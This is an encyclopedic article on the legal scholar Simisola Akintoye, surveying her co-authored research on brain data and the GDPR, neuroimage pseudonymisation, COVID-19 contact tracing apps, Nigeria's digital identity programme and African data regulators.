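# Simisola Akintoye: career and work on data protection, technology ethics and AI in Africa

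## Career and academic posts

Simisola (Simi) Akintoye is a legal scholar who works on data protection law, the ethics of new technologies and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. She is an Associate Professor in the law school of Northumbria University in Newcastle upon Tyne. She taught law at De Montfort University in Leicester until some time between 2022 and 2025, and many web pages still list her there. While at De Montfort she was also data protection officer of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year brain research programme that the European Union funded from 2013.

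Most of her publications deal with personal data and the terms on which others may use it. They cover brain scans and recordings, COVID-19 contact tracing apps and Nigeria's digital identity scheme. She later turned to AI in African countries, the subject of two books she co-edited, published in 2023 and 2025. She seldom publishes alone. All 17 works in De Montfort University's *Recent Research outputs*, which covers 2019 to 2023, have at least two authors, so most of the positions associated with her are joint ones.

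### From Leicester to Newcastle

De Montfort University hired Akintoye on a Vice-Chancellor's 2020 Lectureship, a type of post it created after 2014 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. Holders could spend half their time on research in the first year and had a personal research budget of up to £5,000. She was one of eleven such recruits in law, according to the *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, the law school's submission to the 2021 national assessment of research at British universities.

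The lectureships were part of an effort to build up research in a large school that mainly taught, with over 1,700 students. Between the 2014 and 2021 assessments, its research staff grew from 11 to 24. Its main strength was criminal law, in which seven of its professors specialised. Akintoye's field was much smaller there, and De Montfort University grouped her work with its research in medical law.

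*Responsible AI in Africa* (Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye, 2023) lists Akintoye as a senior lecturer in law at De Montfort University's Centre for Law, Justice and Society, which has been the law school's research centre since 2020. According to the book's note on contributors, she also worked as a data protection consultant and co-chaired AI Policy in Africa at the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where researchers study the ethical and social effects of computing. Most of her regular co-authors came from that centre, not the law school.

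Two years later, *Trustworthy AI* (Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, 2025) lists her as Associate Professor of Law at Northumbria and refers to the Human Brain Project in the past tense. The notes in the two books do not give her law degrees, the university that awarded her doctorate or the date of her move. Simisola Akintola, the professor of health law whose degrees appear in the University of Ibadan's *Dean's Profile*, is a different person, though her doctoral subject, the use of stored tissue and data in research, makes the two easy to confuse. Vanessa Bettinson and Gavin Dingwall, who were professors of criminal law at De Montfort at the time of the 2021 assessment, have also moved to Northumbria, where they hold chairs.

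### Company law and development

Three of the 17 works on De Montfort's list are not about data. In 2019 Akintoye and A. Joshua published an article in the *Denning Law Journal* on the rule of law as a precondition for the right to development in Africa, meaning people's claim to share in economic and social progress. A 2020 article with Chijoke-Mgbame, Mgbame and Ohalehi examines how corporate governance affects a firm's performance and what it discloses about its social responsibility where such disclosure is voluntary. In 2021 Akintoye and Akanmidu, who had joined De Montfort through the same lectureship scheme, published a chapter on sustainability in Nigeria's multinational oil companies in a book about carrying out the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in Nigeria.

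Akintoye's interest in corporate sustainability continued alongside her work on technology ethics. Her first listed paper on the ethics of brain research also dates from 2019, and Eke and colleagues still name corporate sustainability among her interests in the 2025 book. The subjects overlap somewhat, since data protection law also concerns what an organisation must disclose about its conduct and who checks it.

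### The Human Brain Project

The programme that turned Akintoye towards brain data was one of four "flagships", the largest scientific projects the European Union had ever funded. According to Campus Biotech's *Research Team* page, it had some 500 scientists at more than 100 universities, teaching hospitals and research centres. They were mainly building shared tools: a way for laboratories to use each other's brain data, software that replicates the brain's structure and activity, and the computing power for both. The result is EBRAINS, the name of both the research infrastructure and the organisation responsible for it.

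Sharing brain data across Europe raises a legal problem because much of it comes from patients and volunteers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018, as the Paris Brain Institute notes. It requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using personal data, tell people what it does with the data and keep the data secure. The HealthDataCloud, a federated system planned by EBRAINS, is an example of what compliance involves in a laboratory. It would let research groups in several countries work with sensitive brain data by linking separate data stores instead of pooling them, with defined routes for sharing data and results. The system is based on a secure research platform at the Charité, the university hospital in Berlin.

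Personal data are information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, even indirectly. EBRAINS's *Protection of your personal data* follows the regulation in giving a name, an identification number, location data and an online identifier as examples of identifiers. A participant number in a scanning study means nothing to a stranger, but the hospital that keeps the list of names can trace it to one patient, so the scan filed under that number is personal data in the hospital's hands.

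The GDPR requires public authorities, and organisations whose main business involves sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation on the law, monitors its compliance, and is meant to be independent of the people whose work is under scrutiny. At the University of Bath, the officer assesses privacy risks, oversees responses to people's requests to see the data held on them, and investigates breaches and near misses. In the Human Brain Project, the same role covered a consortium of institutions in many countries.

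Akintoye held that role and was also task lead for compliance, data protection, data governance and data management. Data governance is broader than data protection. It covers the rules, roles and procedures that determine who may collect, use and share data, and who is accountable for it. A lab can comply with the GDPR and still not have decided which outside team gets access to a dataset first. As part of the job, she contributed with Will Knight and Damian Eke to EBRAINS's *Data Governance*, a training page for researchers with a video and a quiz that puts the user in a professor's position. The job also brought her close to the engineering. She is one of 44 authors of a 2022 article on The Virtual Brain, a brain simulator that EBRAINS offers as a cloud service, and nearly all the others are scientists and software developers.

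The project also went beyond compliance by adopting responsible research and innovation, which builds ethical reflection and public involvement into research while it is under way. In traditional research ethics, reviewers tend to ask before a study begins whether it will harm or deceive the participants. Under responsible research and innovation, researchers also ask what the work is for and who will benefit, and they keep asking while they can still change course. The Human Brain Project, for example, made its ethics and society group part of the programme instead of leaving ethics to outside reviewers. An anthology of that group's work (Human Brain Project, 2023) names the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers as the group's first leaders. Bernd Carsten Stahl of De Montfort was Ethics Director, and Lars Klüver ran public engagement.

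Stahl's team in Leicester managed ethics for the whole Human Brain Project. The law school supplied Akintoye and Samanta, a medical lawyer, to work with colleagues in computer science and in health and life sciences. De Montfort University described Akintoye's contribution as "expertise in ethics and data protection". This mix of disciplines was typical of the project. Its *Opinion and Action Plan on Data Protection and Privacy* was drawn up by a group that included neuroethicists from Uppsala, the leader of the project's neuroinformatics platform in Oslo, Stahl as Ethics Director and members of an ethics advisory board.

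The arrangement explains much about Akintoye's later papers on brain data. Philosophers and neuroscientists co-wrote them, and they start from problems that a working research infrastructure had run into. It also affects how far readers can rely on them. Members of the project who write about its handling of data or its approach to responsibility know things that an outsider would not, but they are describing arrangements they helped to design, so their accounts are not independent evaluations.

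### The main collaborators

Of Akintoye's 17 works on the De Montfort list, Eke co-wrote or co-edited nine and Stahl eight, with some overlap. George Ogoh is named on three and Kutoma Wakunuma on two. Only the works on development and company law include none of the four.

Stahl, the senior figure, directed the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where he worked on philosophical problems at the intersection of business, technology and information, particularly responsible research and innovation. In his foreword to the 2025 book, he treats AI as part of an "ecosystem" of social, technical, economic and political conditions, so a traffic management system, in his example, may work well in Nairobi and fail in Copenhagen. This idea is useful to lawyers but also awkward, because legislators often write a single rule for a technology wherever it operates. Akintoye and her fellow editors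 thank him in the book as "a special mentor to all of us".

Eke came to the subject from philosophy and took a doctorate in computer ethics at De Montfort, according to the UNGA76 Science Summit's *Co-convenor* profile. He coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project while Akintoye was its data protection officer, so the two worked on closely related problems. He also chaired a task force on data governance for the International Brain Initiative, where his work extended beyond European law to how countries with different rules can exchange brain data. He is the first-named editor of both books on AI in Africa and the first author of the study of Nigeria's identity scheme.

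Ogoh, a research fellow on the Human Brain Project, has published on perhaps the widest range of technologies, including virtual reality, 3D printing, AI and contact tracing apps. His themes of responsible innovation, data governance and data protection overlap most closely with Akintoye's.

Wakunuma has a different background, in information systems and digital technology for development. Her research compares the social effects of new technologies in richer and poorer parts of the world, with particular attention to gender. In work that Eke and colleagues cite in the 2023 book, she and her co-authors objected that responsible innovation was an idea from the Global North, developed with little reference to what it might mean elsewhere, and asked that it take account of community initiatives and indigenous knowledge. The objection applies to the Human Brain Project, which had adopted responsible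 innovation as its approach. Her two listed works with Akintoye, the 2023 book and a chapter in it on chatbots in Nigeria, both concern AI in Africa.

The Leicester group has since dispersed. Stahl, Eke and Ogoh moved to the School of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham. A paper on brain data governance by Ochang, Eke and Stahl lists both the old and new addresses for all three. Wakunuma stayed at De Montfort, where by 2025 she was interim co-director of the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. With Akintoye at Northumbria, the four editors of *Trustworthy AI* worked at three universities, and only she held a post in a law school.

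## Brain data and European data protection law

The GDPR has no separate category for brain data, meaning recordings or images of a person's brain structure or activity and anything inferred from them, so lawyers have to fit them into broader categories such as health data. Akintoye and five co-authors examined whether the regulation covers brain data adequately in *Is the European Data Protection Regulation sufficient to deal with emerging data* (Rainey, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that it can, but only if brain data get the same protection as medical data, whatever the reason for recording them.

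### Why a brain recording is personal data

Many consumer devices use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the head pick up the brain's electrical activity. The raw signal is of little use until software filters it, picks out features and classifies them. Signals connected with movement, for instance, can then steer a robotic arm. Much of the legal argument depends on the fact that someone who keeps the raw recording can later run different software on it and learn something else about the same person.

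The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything a company might do with a recording, including storing it. It is less obvious whether the recording is personal data. On this question, Rainey and colleagues relied on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *Nowak* (2017), a man who had failed an accountancy exam wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers could be personal data because they were linked to him and examiners used them to assess him. In *Breyer* (2016), it reached a similar result for a changing IP address because the website's operator had legal means of identifying the user through the authorities and the internet provider.

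A headset that monitors tiredness or stress resembles the exam because it produces data about one wearer that others can use to judge that person. EMOTIV's MN8, for example, is marketed for "wellness, safety, and productivity" at work. Many devices also need calibrating to their user, which ties the recording to that person even without a name. A manufacturer could hardly avoid data protection law by anonymising the data, because the device would then stop responding to its user's particular brain. This argument is convincing for a device in use but weaker for an old recording with no surviving link to a user, where it depends on machine learning one day becoming good enough to identify the person.

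### Purpose and sensitivity

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of personal data, including data on health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Anyone processing such data must meet one of a list of conditions, such as having the person's explicit consent. Rainey and colleagues cite research that tries to predict age, sexual orientation and political leaning from the brain. They call fears about reading thoughts premature, but they think a wrong prediction still matters if others believe it shows what is in someone's mind.

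On their reading, the extra protection depends on the purpose of the recording. A speech prosthesis picks up signals from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw, and turns imagined speech into sound for a person who cannot speak. Its recordings serve a medical purpose, so they normally count as health data. A gaming headset may record equally revealing signals, but because it does so for entertainment, its data seem to fall outside that category.

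The headset also collects far more data than it needs. Rainey and colleagues call the surplus "brain data exhaust" and expect technology companies to want it for profiling. The GDPR forbids reuse incompatible with the original purpose, but a user who accepted terms about "optimising" the device may have agreed to a lot of later processing without knowing what it would involve. Software that keeps learning also makes the eventual uses hard to state in advance.

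They propose grading data by what processing could reveal rather than by why it was collected. In practice, they would treat all brain data as sensitive, on a par with medical data. They present this mainly as a way of interpreting the existing regulation, and suggest that early action might reduce the need for new "neurorights", special rights protecting the brain and mind. They concede that stronger classification will not stop people from trading their data for a useful service.

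The premise about purpose is the weak point. The Article 9 list that they quote sets an explicit purpose condition only for biometric data, which count when used to identify someone uniquely. For health data, the wording refers to what the data concern. A year later, Akintoye and Stahl took this other view as co-authors of *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* (Eke, Aasebø and colleagues, 2021). They and their colleagues wrote that it does not matter who collects health data or with what device, and classed brain images as health data because they can reveal a person's past, present or future health.

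If that reading is right, much of the gap closes without reinterpretation, leaving only recordings that reveal nothing about health until someone analyses them. A test based on potential would cover those recordings. But almost any rich set of personal data could reveal something sensitive after enough processing, so the test needs a limit, which Rainey and colleagues do not supply.

### Legal neuroexceptionalism

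In *Legal Neuroexceptionalism*, Hallinan, Akintoye and colleagues (2023) examined the idea that the brain, or data about it, calls for special treatment in law. They modelled the term "neuroexceptionalism" on "genetic exceptionalism", from a decades-old debate over whether genetic data need special legislation. They split neuroexceptionalism into two claims, that brain data are exceptional and that new, specific legislation is the best response, so someone can accept the first and reject the second.

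An exception is a departure from a norm, and for Hallinan and colleagues that norm must matter to law. They describe several ways of finding one. The public may come to see brain data as special and press legislators to agree. Ethical argument may show that existing rights were developed with little thought for machines that represent a person's mental states. Brain data may also disrupt a legal concept, for example if scans that everyone had treated as anonymous turn out to be traceable.

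Other scholars make the first claim more strongly. Marcello Ienca, quoted in *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data*, has called brain information "the most intimate and private of all information". The best objection is that the problems usually affect other kinds of data too. Hallinan and colleagues themselves exclude arguments that only use brain data to illustrate a wider fault in the law. Much of the 2020 paper fails that test, since collecting more data than needed and reusing it later are also problems with phone locations and shopping records. Brain signals differ from a search history because they are largely involuntary, but a heart-rate monitor also records something its wearer cannot readily control.

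Another objection to the appeal to public opinion comes from the philosopher Robert Wachbroit, who argued that perceptions cannot make data exceptional because exceptionalism is supposed to rest on biological facts. Hallinan and colleagues reply that democratic legislatures may act on what citizens believe, within constitutional limits, and that a scientific entry test would be undemocratic. Their reply explains well how a law could come about legitimately, but it does not show that the law would address a real danger.

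The most serious objection to the second claim is that existing law may provide enough protection with less effort and less risk of error. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and courts could apply both to brain scanning case by case. Regulators can issue technical guidance, and research ethics bodies can adapt faster than a parliament. Hallinan and colleagues point out that the future uses of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, are still "radically uncertain", so a new fundamental right might be premature.

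Hallinan and colleagues give an example of a real mismatch that may not justify legislation. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a person's brain patterns change unpredictably over time. Few current uses of stored scans would harm anyone as a result, and medical applications need accurate data anyway. The argument for legislating is that case law depends on someone discovering a harm and going to court. Hallinan and colleagues deliberately take no side, while *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa* takes the more worried view, finding that existing data protection laws leave gaps where devices record or alter brain activity.

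### A brain scan from hospital to shared database

Suppose a European hospital scans a patient's head with MRI and wants to put the scan in a database for researchers. It first replaces the patient's name with a code and keeps the list that links the two. This is called pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details so that data can be linked to a person only by using information kept separately.

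The image itself still shows the shape of the patient's face, which software can use to produce a recognisable portrait. Eke and colleagues compare four ways of dealing with this. Akintoye helped develop the paper's ideas and revised the text, while Eke, Stahl and others drafted it.

| Method | What the hospital removes | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Skull-stripping | Everything except the brain | The software is prone to failure, and studies that need the shape of the head become impossible |
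| Face removal | Some or all of the facial area | The nose, eyes, cheeks and parts of the skull disappear, which can make automatic measurements of brain volume fail |
| Face blurring | Detail of the face and ears | Most of the data survive, but the risk of identification may be higher |
| Face replacement | The patient's face, exchanged for an average one | The original geometry of the head changes |

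Removing the skull or face from a brain scan affects some later studies more than others. A team measuring one structure inside the brain may not need the skull, but a team combining the scan with EEG needs the shape of the head to work out where in the brain a signal began, and a missing face can distort the result.

None of these methods guarantees anonymity. Eke and colleagues report an experiment in which face recognition software still identified 28% to 38% of participants after standard face removal. Another, which applied neural networks to scans from 581 people, showed that it may be possible to reconstruct blurred faces. Patterns of connection between brain regions are also distinctive, and one study used them to re-identify people with 95% accuracy.

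To identify someone from a brain scan, an attacker needs a second scan or other information already connected to a name, so these figures do not mean that a stranger could name 95% of the people in a database. Eke and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that such links exist. Some children have posted pictures of their own brains online after taking part in a study, and one database published a spreadsheet with participants' dates of birth next to the scans.

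Under the GDPR, a scan is personal data if anyone could identify the patient by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and available technology. The hospital's list is such a means, so the coded scan remains personal data there. United States health privacy law is more lenient and exempts "de-identified" records from its main restrictions even if some risk of identification remains. Full anonymisation would require a more drastic step, such as averaging many people's scans, which makes the result useless for studying individuals.

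Eke and colleagues recommend controlling who gets the scan instead of removing more information from it. Their safeguards include encryption, vetting applicants and contracts that forbid attempts to identify anyone. The wording of the consent form also matters, because a patient who agreed to share "anonymised" data has not agreed to share pseudonymised data. In August 2021 they checked 13 databases, and none had the full set of measures. They warn that unrestricted sharing of individual scans from people protected by the GDPR "may well be illegal".

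The review was not independent, because it included EBRAINS, on which several of the authors worked, and praised the Donders Repository at Radboud University, where another author worked. The authors do admit that a committee employed by a database has an interest in releasing data.

A ruling by the EU Court of Justice on 4 September 2025 makes the legal position depend more on who holds the data. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the board could match to names. The court held that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data, and so may fall outside the law, for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the board's duty to inform the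 commenters about who would receive their comments depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the data.

The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Under the ruling, a university with no access to the hospital's list and no practical way of matching the scan to a named person might not hold personal data. This weakens the position of Eke and colleagues, who argued that even a low risk of identification kept the data within the GDPR. *Accelerating Research on Brain Aging*, published in 2026, still states without qualification that pseudonymised data are personal data. That is now too broad for some recipients, though it holds for the hospital, which must still tell patients where their scans go. The ruling helps open databases least, because anyone may download the files, including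 people with face recognition software or a second scan. This makes controlled access more attractive legally as well as ethically.

### Responsibility by design

An ethics committee that approved a data-sharing plan when face removal still counted as anonymisation could not have assessed attacks that nobody had yet tried. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Research Ethics*, argued that advance approval encourages box-ticking and lets researchers treat ethics as a job for specialists. Committees also tend to assume that the research has a good aim, which is reasonable for most medical studies but less so for computing research with possible military uses.

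The alternative they proposed draws on the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in open discussion. The Human Brain Project applied this idea through regular conversations. Each subproject had an "ethics rapporteur" who knew the science and raised problems with the ethics team, and the project paired these rapporteurs with outside experts from its advisory board. Even the compliance survey for research leaders often led to a longer discussion about which rules applied. Akintoye worked on the legal review and data protection, and Stahl wrote the first draft of the paper.

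The paper acknowledges several drawbacks. Ethics and society work took about 3% of a budget of more than €400 million, which few projects could match. Junior researchers do not argue with professors or European Commission officials as equals, and organised groups could use an open debate to obstruct research they dislike. There was also no comparable project without the dialogues, so nobody could measure their effect. The paper's conclusion that this approach is "the only way forward" is therefore too strong.

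Dialogue of this kind also depends on project funding. In *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design*, Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2021) asked what would survive when that funding ended. They used "responsibility by design" to mean building responsible research and innovation into the organisation, tools and user community of EBRAINS, so that it would continue as part of normal operation. The project began moving data protection and data governance from the separate ethics group to other parts of the programme. It also planned to train future users and give them ways to influence priorities.

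Ethics approval for the brain scan would settle whether the patient had consented and how the hospital should prepare the file. Responsibility by design would also require someone at the database to reconsider that method when a new attack appears, and it would require a way for patients and researchers to question what the scans are for.

Legal duties tend to crowd out these wider aims. The GDPR made it possible to find resources for a data protection officer, but foresight and public engagement had no such legal deadline. Stahl and colleagues expected the same imbalance in EBRAINS, whose member states would have to decide what to pay for. EBRAINS was still being developed in 2021, so responsibility by design was an untested proposal. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (2023) describes one attempt to carry it out, a toolkit for passing the project's methods on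 to EBRAINS.

### Neural data laws since 2020

Chile has since acted on the consumer gap that Rainey and colleagues described. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "cerebral activity and the information drawn from it". In 2023 its Supreme Court unanimously ordered the company Emotiv to delete a consumer's brain data, a ruling that *Mental privacy* recounts. The 2020 paper had used Emotiv's workplace device as an example.

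The claimant, Guido Girardi, complained among other things that Emotiv kept users' brain data for research after they closed their accounts, according to *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. This is close to the reuse that the 2020 paper warned about. Emotiv answered that it complied with Chilean law and the stricter GDPR. The case only partly supports calls for new rights, because Girardi relied on Chile's ordinary data protection law as well as the constitution.

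In the United States, Colorado, California and Montana have added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect. This is very close to the 2020 recommendation to keep a general law and move brain data into its better-protected class. It also falls between the options in the 2023 paper, since these states legislated specifically for brain data without writing a separate code. Washington has a broader consumer health data law that covers neurotechnology but wasn't designed for it. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* finds no comparable federal action, so protection still depends on where a user lives.

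UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in 2025. The 2024 draft, which *Cognitive frontiers* discusses, described both brain data and "cognitive biometric data", which include inferences about mental states from other sensors, as "uniquely sensitive". This supports the 2020 view that what data can reveal matters more than why someone collected them. It also makes it harder to argue that brain data differ in kind from other data about the body. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, a 2026 paper on monitoring people in demanding jobs, cites the adopted text in arguing that employers should not reuse raw EEG for discipline or productivity scores.

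The classification of brain data remained unresolved in Europe after the 2020 paper. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, asked policymakers to clarify the legal status of brain data under the GDPR. According to Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata the new epicenter of data protection*, data protection authorities for the EU institutions, Spain and the United Kingdom have published on the subject. Hallinan and colleagues thought this kind of regulatory response might make new legislation unnecessary. Christoph Bublitz, a co-author of the 2020 paper, went further at a 2023 conference summarised in *HYBRIDMINDS*, where he suggested recognising a right to mental self-determination and updating data protection law to regulate brain data.

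## Contact tracing, digital identity and public trust

An organisation can comply with data protection law and still give people little reason to trust it. Processing is lawful if it has a legal ground and meets the duties in the legislation. People accept a system if they use it or at least tolerate it. It deserves their trust if they have good reason to think that its operator will use their data only for the stated purpose, and that someone independent will intervene if it does not. People may accept a system they distrust because they have no alternative, or refuse one that deserves their trust. Akintoye's research on a British contact tracing app and Nigeria's digital identity programme is relevant to both situations.

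### The Leicester study

Contact tracing apps use Bluetooth to record nearby phones, and warn the user if the owner of one later tests positive. The UK's first app was centralised, meaning phones uploaded their records to a health service server, which worked out whom to warn. In the decentralised system designed by Apple and Google, each phone does the matching itself. The government piloted the centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, but it detected only 4% of iPhones and 75% of Android phones. In June the government switched to the Apple and Google system.

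Later that month, Akintoye, Ogoh and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the perceptions of UK COVID-19 contact tracing app*, asked Black, Asian and minority ethnic residents of Leicester whether they would use the app and why. They advertised through community networks and held six Zoom discussions of about an hour each. Of the 28 adults who took part, three said they would download the app. Most of the others said they would not, and some were undecided, but the paper gives no figures for either group.

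One participant feared that information about where people lived and worked, and whom they met, could reach the police and immigration officials. Another had seen people refused loans because of information from unrelated systems. Participants also worried that employers would insist on the app, or that a false alert would keep someone at home without pay. Several said the problem began long before the app, with how public institutions had treated their communities. The discussions took place during the worldwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

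The switch to a decentralised app gave the government less access to users' data, but one participant found the change of mind itself "suspect". The three people who were willing to use the app wanted to protect public health in communities with high death rates, so their willingness does not show that they trusted the government.

The sample cannot show how common these views were. It included 22 Black participants and only four Asian ones, in a city where most minority residents are Asian. There was no white comparison group, and because the app had not been launched, people could only say what they intended to do. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent, since six sessions of at least five people need 30 participants, unless some attended twice. Akintoye and colleagues acknowledge the small number of Asian participants and advise caution in applying the results elsewhere, but they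 overstate the work's strength by calling it the "first robust study" of marginalised communities' views of the app.

Larger studies support the general finding about trust. The University of Nottingham's *Study shows trust is still at heart of NHS Covid app reluctance* (2021) reports a survey of over 1,000 people, about half of whom had the app. Most users complied fairly well, but problems of trust and understanding held back adoption, particularly in minority communities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that minority ethnic people were more worried than the white majority about how such technologies would use their data, and less likely to use them.

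Participants in Leicester wanted the government to work with community leaders, explain what would happen to the data and regulate against misuse. Regulation matters most for making trust deserved. A law barring police and immigration officers from accessing the data would have addressed the fear of misuse more directly than a publicity campaign.

### Regulating apps and vaccine passports

In a 2022 chapter, Ogoh, Akintoye and six colleagues compared the French, German, Spanish and British contact tracing apps. They found that none of the four governments had explicitly adopted responsible research and innovation, although some of what the governments did included elements of it. They consider this approach hard to apply in an emergency but useful for judging the response. Their download figures also suggest that a more private design alone is not enough to attract users. By June 2021, about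 26% of people in France had downloaded a centralised app, compared with 15% in Spain for a decentralised one.

Vaccine passports involved more organisations. A clinic issues a record, a traveller stores it on a phone and an airline or border officer checks it, often using software from several companies. In *The Digital Network of Networks* (Wilford, McBride et al., 2021), Akintoye and nine co-authors therefore argued that regulators cannot treat the passport as a standalone product. They were especially concerned about passports that used blockchain, a shared ledger designed to prevent changes to past entries. The GDPR gives people rights to correct and erase their data, which are hard to honour in such a ledger. It can also be unclear which organisation is responsible, so they suggested making the participants jointly accountable.

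The argument about networks is sound, but *The Digital Network of Networks* applies its objection to blockchain too broadly. It treats the EU's COVID certificate as a blockchain system because the certificate relied on public key infrastructure, a method of checking digital signatures that doesn't need a blockchain. The paper is more favourable about the certificate's other safeguards, which included a paper version, a 12-month limit and a ban on a central database.

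### Nigeria's identity number

Installing Britain's contact tracing app was voluntary, but enrolling in Nigeria's identity programme is compulsory, so high enrolment is weak evidence of what people think of the programme. The National Identity Management Commission, set up under a 2007 law, runs a central database of citizens and legal residents. The commission takes people's fingerprints, iris scans and facial images at registration centres, and each person receives a National Identification Number that links their records in the database.

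The programme is meant to connect a fragmented system in which at least 13 federal agencies offer identification services. By 2022 people could use the number and its card for payments, identity checks, electronic SIM applications and travel. There were proposals to add health care, pensions, voting, tax and insurance.

*Nigeria's Digital Identification (ID) Management Program* (Eke, Oloyede and colleagues, 2022) examines Nigerians' concerns about the program. Akintoye is the last of the eight authors, and the paper credits her only with reviewing and editing. The team drew up ten possible concerns from the answers of 20 experts, then asked the public about them in an online questionnaire shared on social media. Of the 305 respondents, 274 had enrolled in the program, and 182 of those (66.4%) did not trust the government to use their data responsibly.

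Of those asked about their concerns, 75.6% chose privacy and security, 54.9% human rights abuses, 54.5% discrimination or exclusion, and 53.1% the lack of an effective data protection law. The question went only to people who distrusted the government or had not enrolled, so these percentages overstate how common the concerns were among all respondents. The percentages are consistent with a group of 213, so 75.6% represents about 161 people, or 53% of the full sample.

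About 69% of respondents had a degree. Eke and colleagues think the mix of education levels makes the results easier to generalise, but the survey missed people without internet access, who may well find it hardest to enrol. It also did not examine differences by ethnicity or religion, so the paper has less evidence on cultural concerns than its title suggests.

The programme's history gives firmer grounds for distrust. A French court fined Sagem for paying bribes to win contracts in Nigeria, and the identity commission later kept on Sagem's successor, IDEMIA, to run the biometric system. In August 2020 the commission released a mobile app that showed the personal details of random citizens, and withdrew it two days later. Nigeria had no data protection act at the time. Eke and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had assessed the redesigned system's privacy risks, because the assessment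 they found dated from 2009.

A central database also creates risks when it works as planned. A government could use it to track people or cut them off from services, and a single breach could expose everyone's data. Some people, such as older people whose fingerprints have faded, may be unable to enrol.

### Consent and the entrance exam

Young Nigerians were relieved to learn that they would not need an identity number to register for the country's university entrance exam after all, according to Adegoke of the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative Nigeria. If the number had been required, a student could have refused to hand over fingerprints only by giving up the exam. Agreeing under that pressure is not free consent, however clearly the form explains what will happen to the data. Students who live far from a registration centre might have had no real choice. Some people in the survey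 who had not enrolled mentioned a lack of local centres or a fee of about 5,000 naira.

Eke and colleagues list the lack of informed consent among the programme's faults, but better information would not help this student. A state can also lawfully collect data without consent, for instance to perform a task in the public interest. It is more useful to ask whether the exam board needs this number when a passport or school record could identify the candidate. India's Supreme Court upheld the country's biometric identity system but rejected its use to identify exam candidates. Accepting other documents would give students a real choice and protect those who cannot enrol.

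### The case for the programme

People without recognised identification already struggle to use many services. The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital ID and the Nigerian inclusion question* argues that wider enrolment would protect women, children, refugees, disabled people and others from exclusion. According to Africa Portal's *Digital Identity in Nigeria*, the government also wanted to improve security and make its departments more efficient by aligning their databases. It had enrolled 56 million people by June 2021. Owolabi, who sees the programme as central to Nigeria's digital economy, reports that the commission had issued 121 million identity numbers by 30 June 2025.

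The programme's benefits depend on how easily people can enrol and what they can do with the number. Okunoye (2024) visited Ajegunle, a poor settlement in Lagos, in April 2022. Residents described a difficult enrolment process and questioned whether the number helped them make a living. Owolabi also warns that the programme could fall short without more inclusive access. Each time another service requires the number, people without one are worse off, even though it becomes more valuable to those who have it.

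Eke and colleagues recommended storing the data in a decentralised system. If the government kept the central database, they wanted it to publish its risk assessments and guarantee in law that it would not use the data for discrimination or intrusive surveillance. They also proposed citizens' juries and other public consultation. These safeguards would need a regulator able to enforce them against the government.

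### Regulators in five countries

*Responsible Data Governance in Africa* (Eke, Ochang et al., 2022) examined whether such regulators existed. Akintoye was one of nine contributors to the white paper, which Eke led. It draws on documents, legal analysis and focus groups.

| Country | Independence of the regulator | Money and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | A government ministry supervised the original regulator; an executive decision, not a statute, created its 2022 replacement | The original regulator had IT specialists but too little expertise in law and ethics |
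| Morocco | Debatable | Staff training had become less frequent since 2013 |
| Kenya | The commissioner had to consult a government minister on setting up directorates | Parliament provided a budget, but the commissioner wanted more |
| Mauritius | Independent by law, but attached to a ministry | The office was short of staff and could not afford police officers to help with prosecutions |
| South Africa | Subject only to the constitution and the law | Mostly legal expertise; lack of money prevented it from carrying out its full mandate |

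The white paper's main criticism is that these countries had data protection laws or regulations but no law for data governance as a whole. Personal data had some protection, but the quality and sharing of other data, such as farming or environmental records, had little regulation. Few organisations had staff responsible for data governance, and universities rarely taught it. Eke and colleagues called for data governance laws, preferably a single law for all of Africa, and for independent, adequately funded regulators. They also wanted the rules to reflect African values.

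The evidence on regulators is more convincing than some of the wider claims. The team found no institutions researching data governance in Morocco or Mauritius, but conceded that some might exist with no online presence. Language difficulties also prevented them from finding out how Morocco's regulator was funded. Their conclusion about weak independence fits Nigeria far better than South Africa. The broader mandate in the proposed new laws would do little for a regulator that cannot afford enough staff.

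### Enforcement and AI since 2022

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 filled the most obvious legal gap identified in both 2022 publications, but enforcement has been slower to develop. In *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, Faturoti and Juma (2025) found that Kenya had made measurable progress while Nigeria still faced basic problems. They recommended greater independence and technical capacity for regulators, as did the 2022 white paper.

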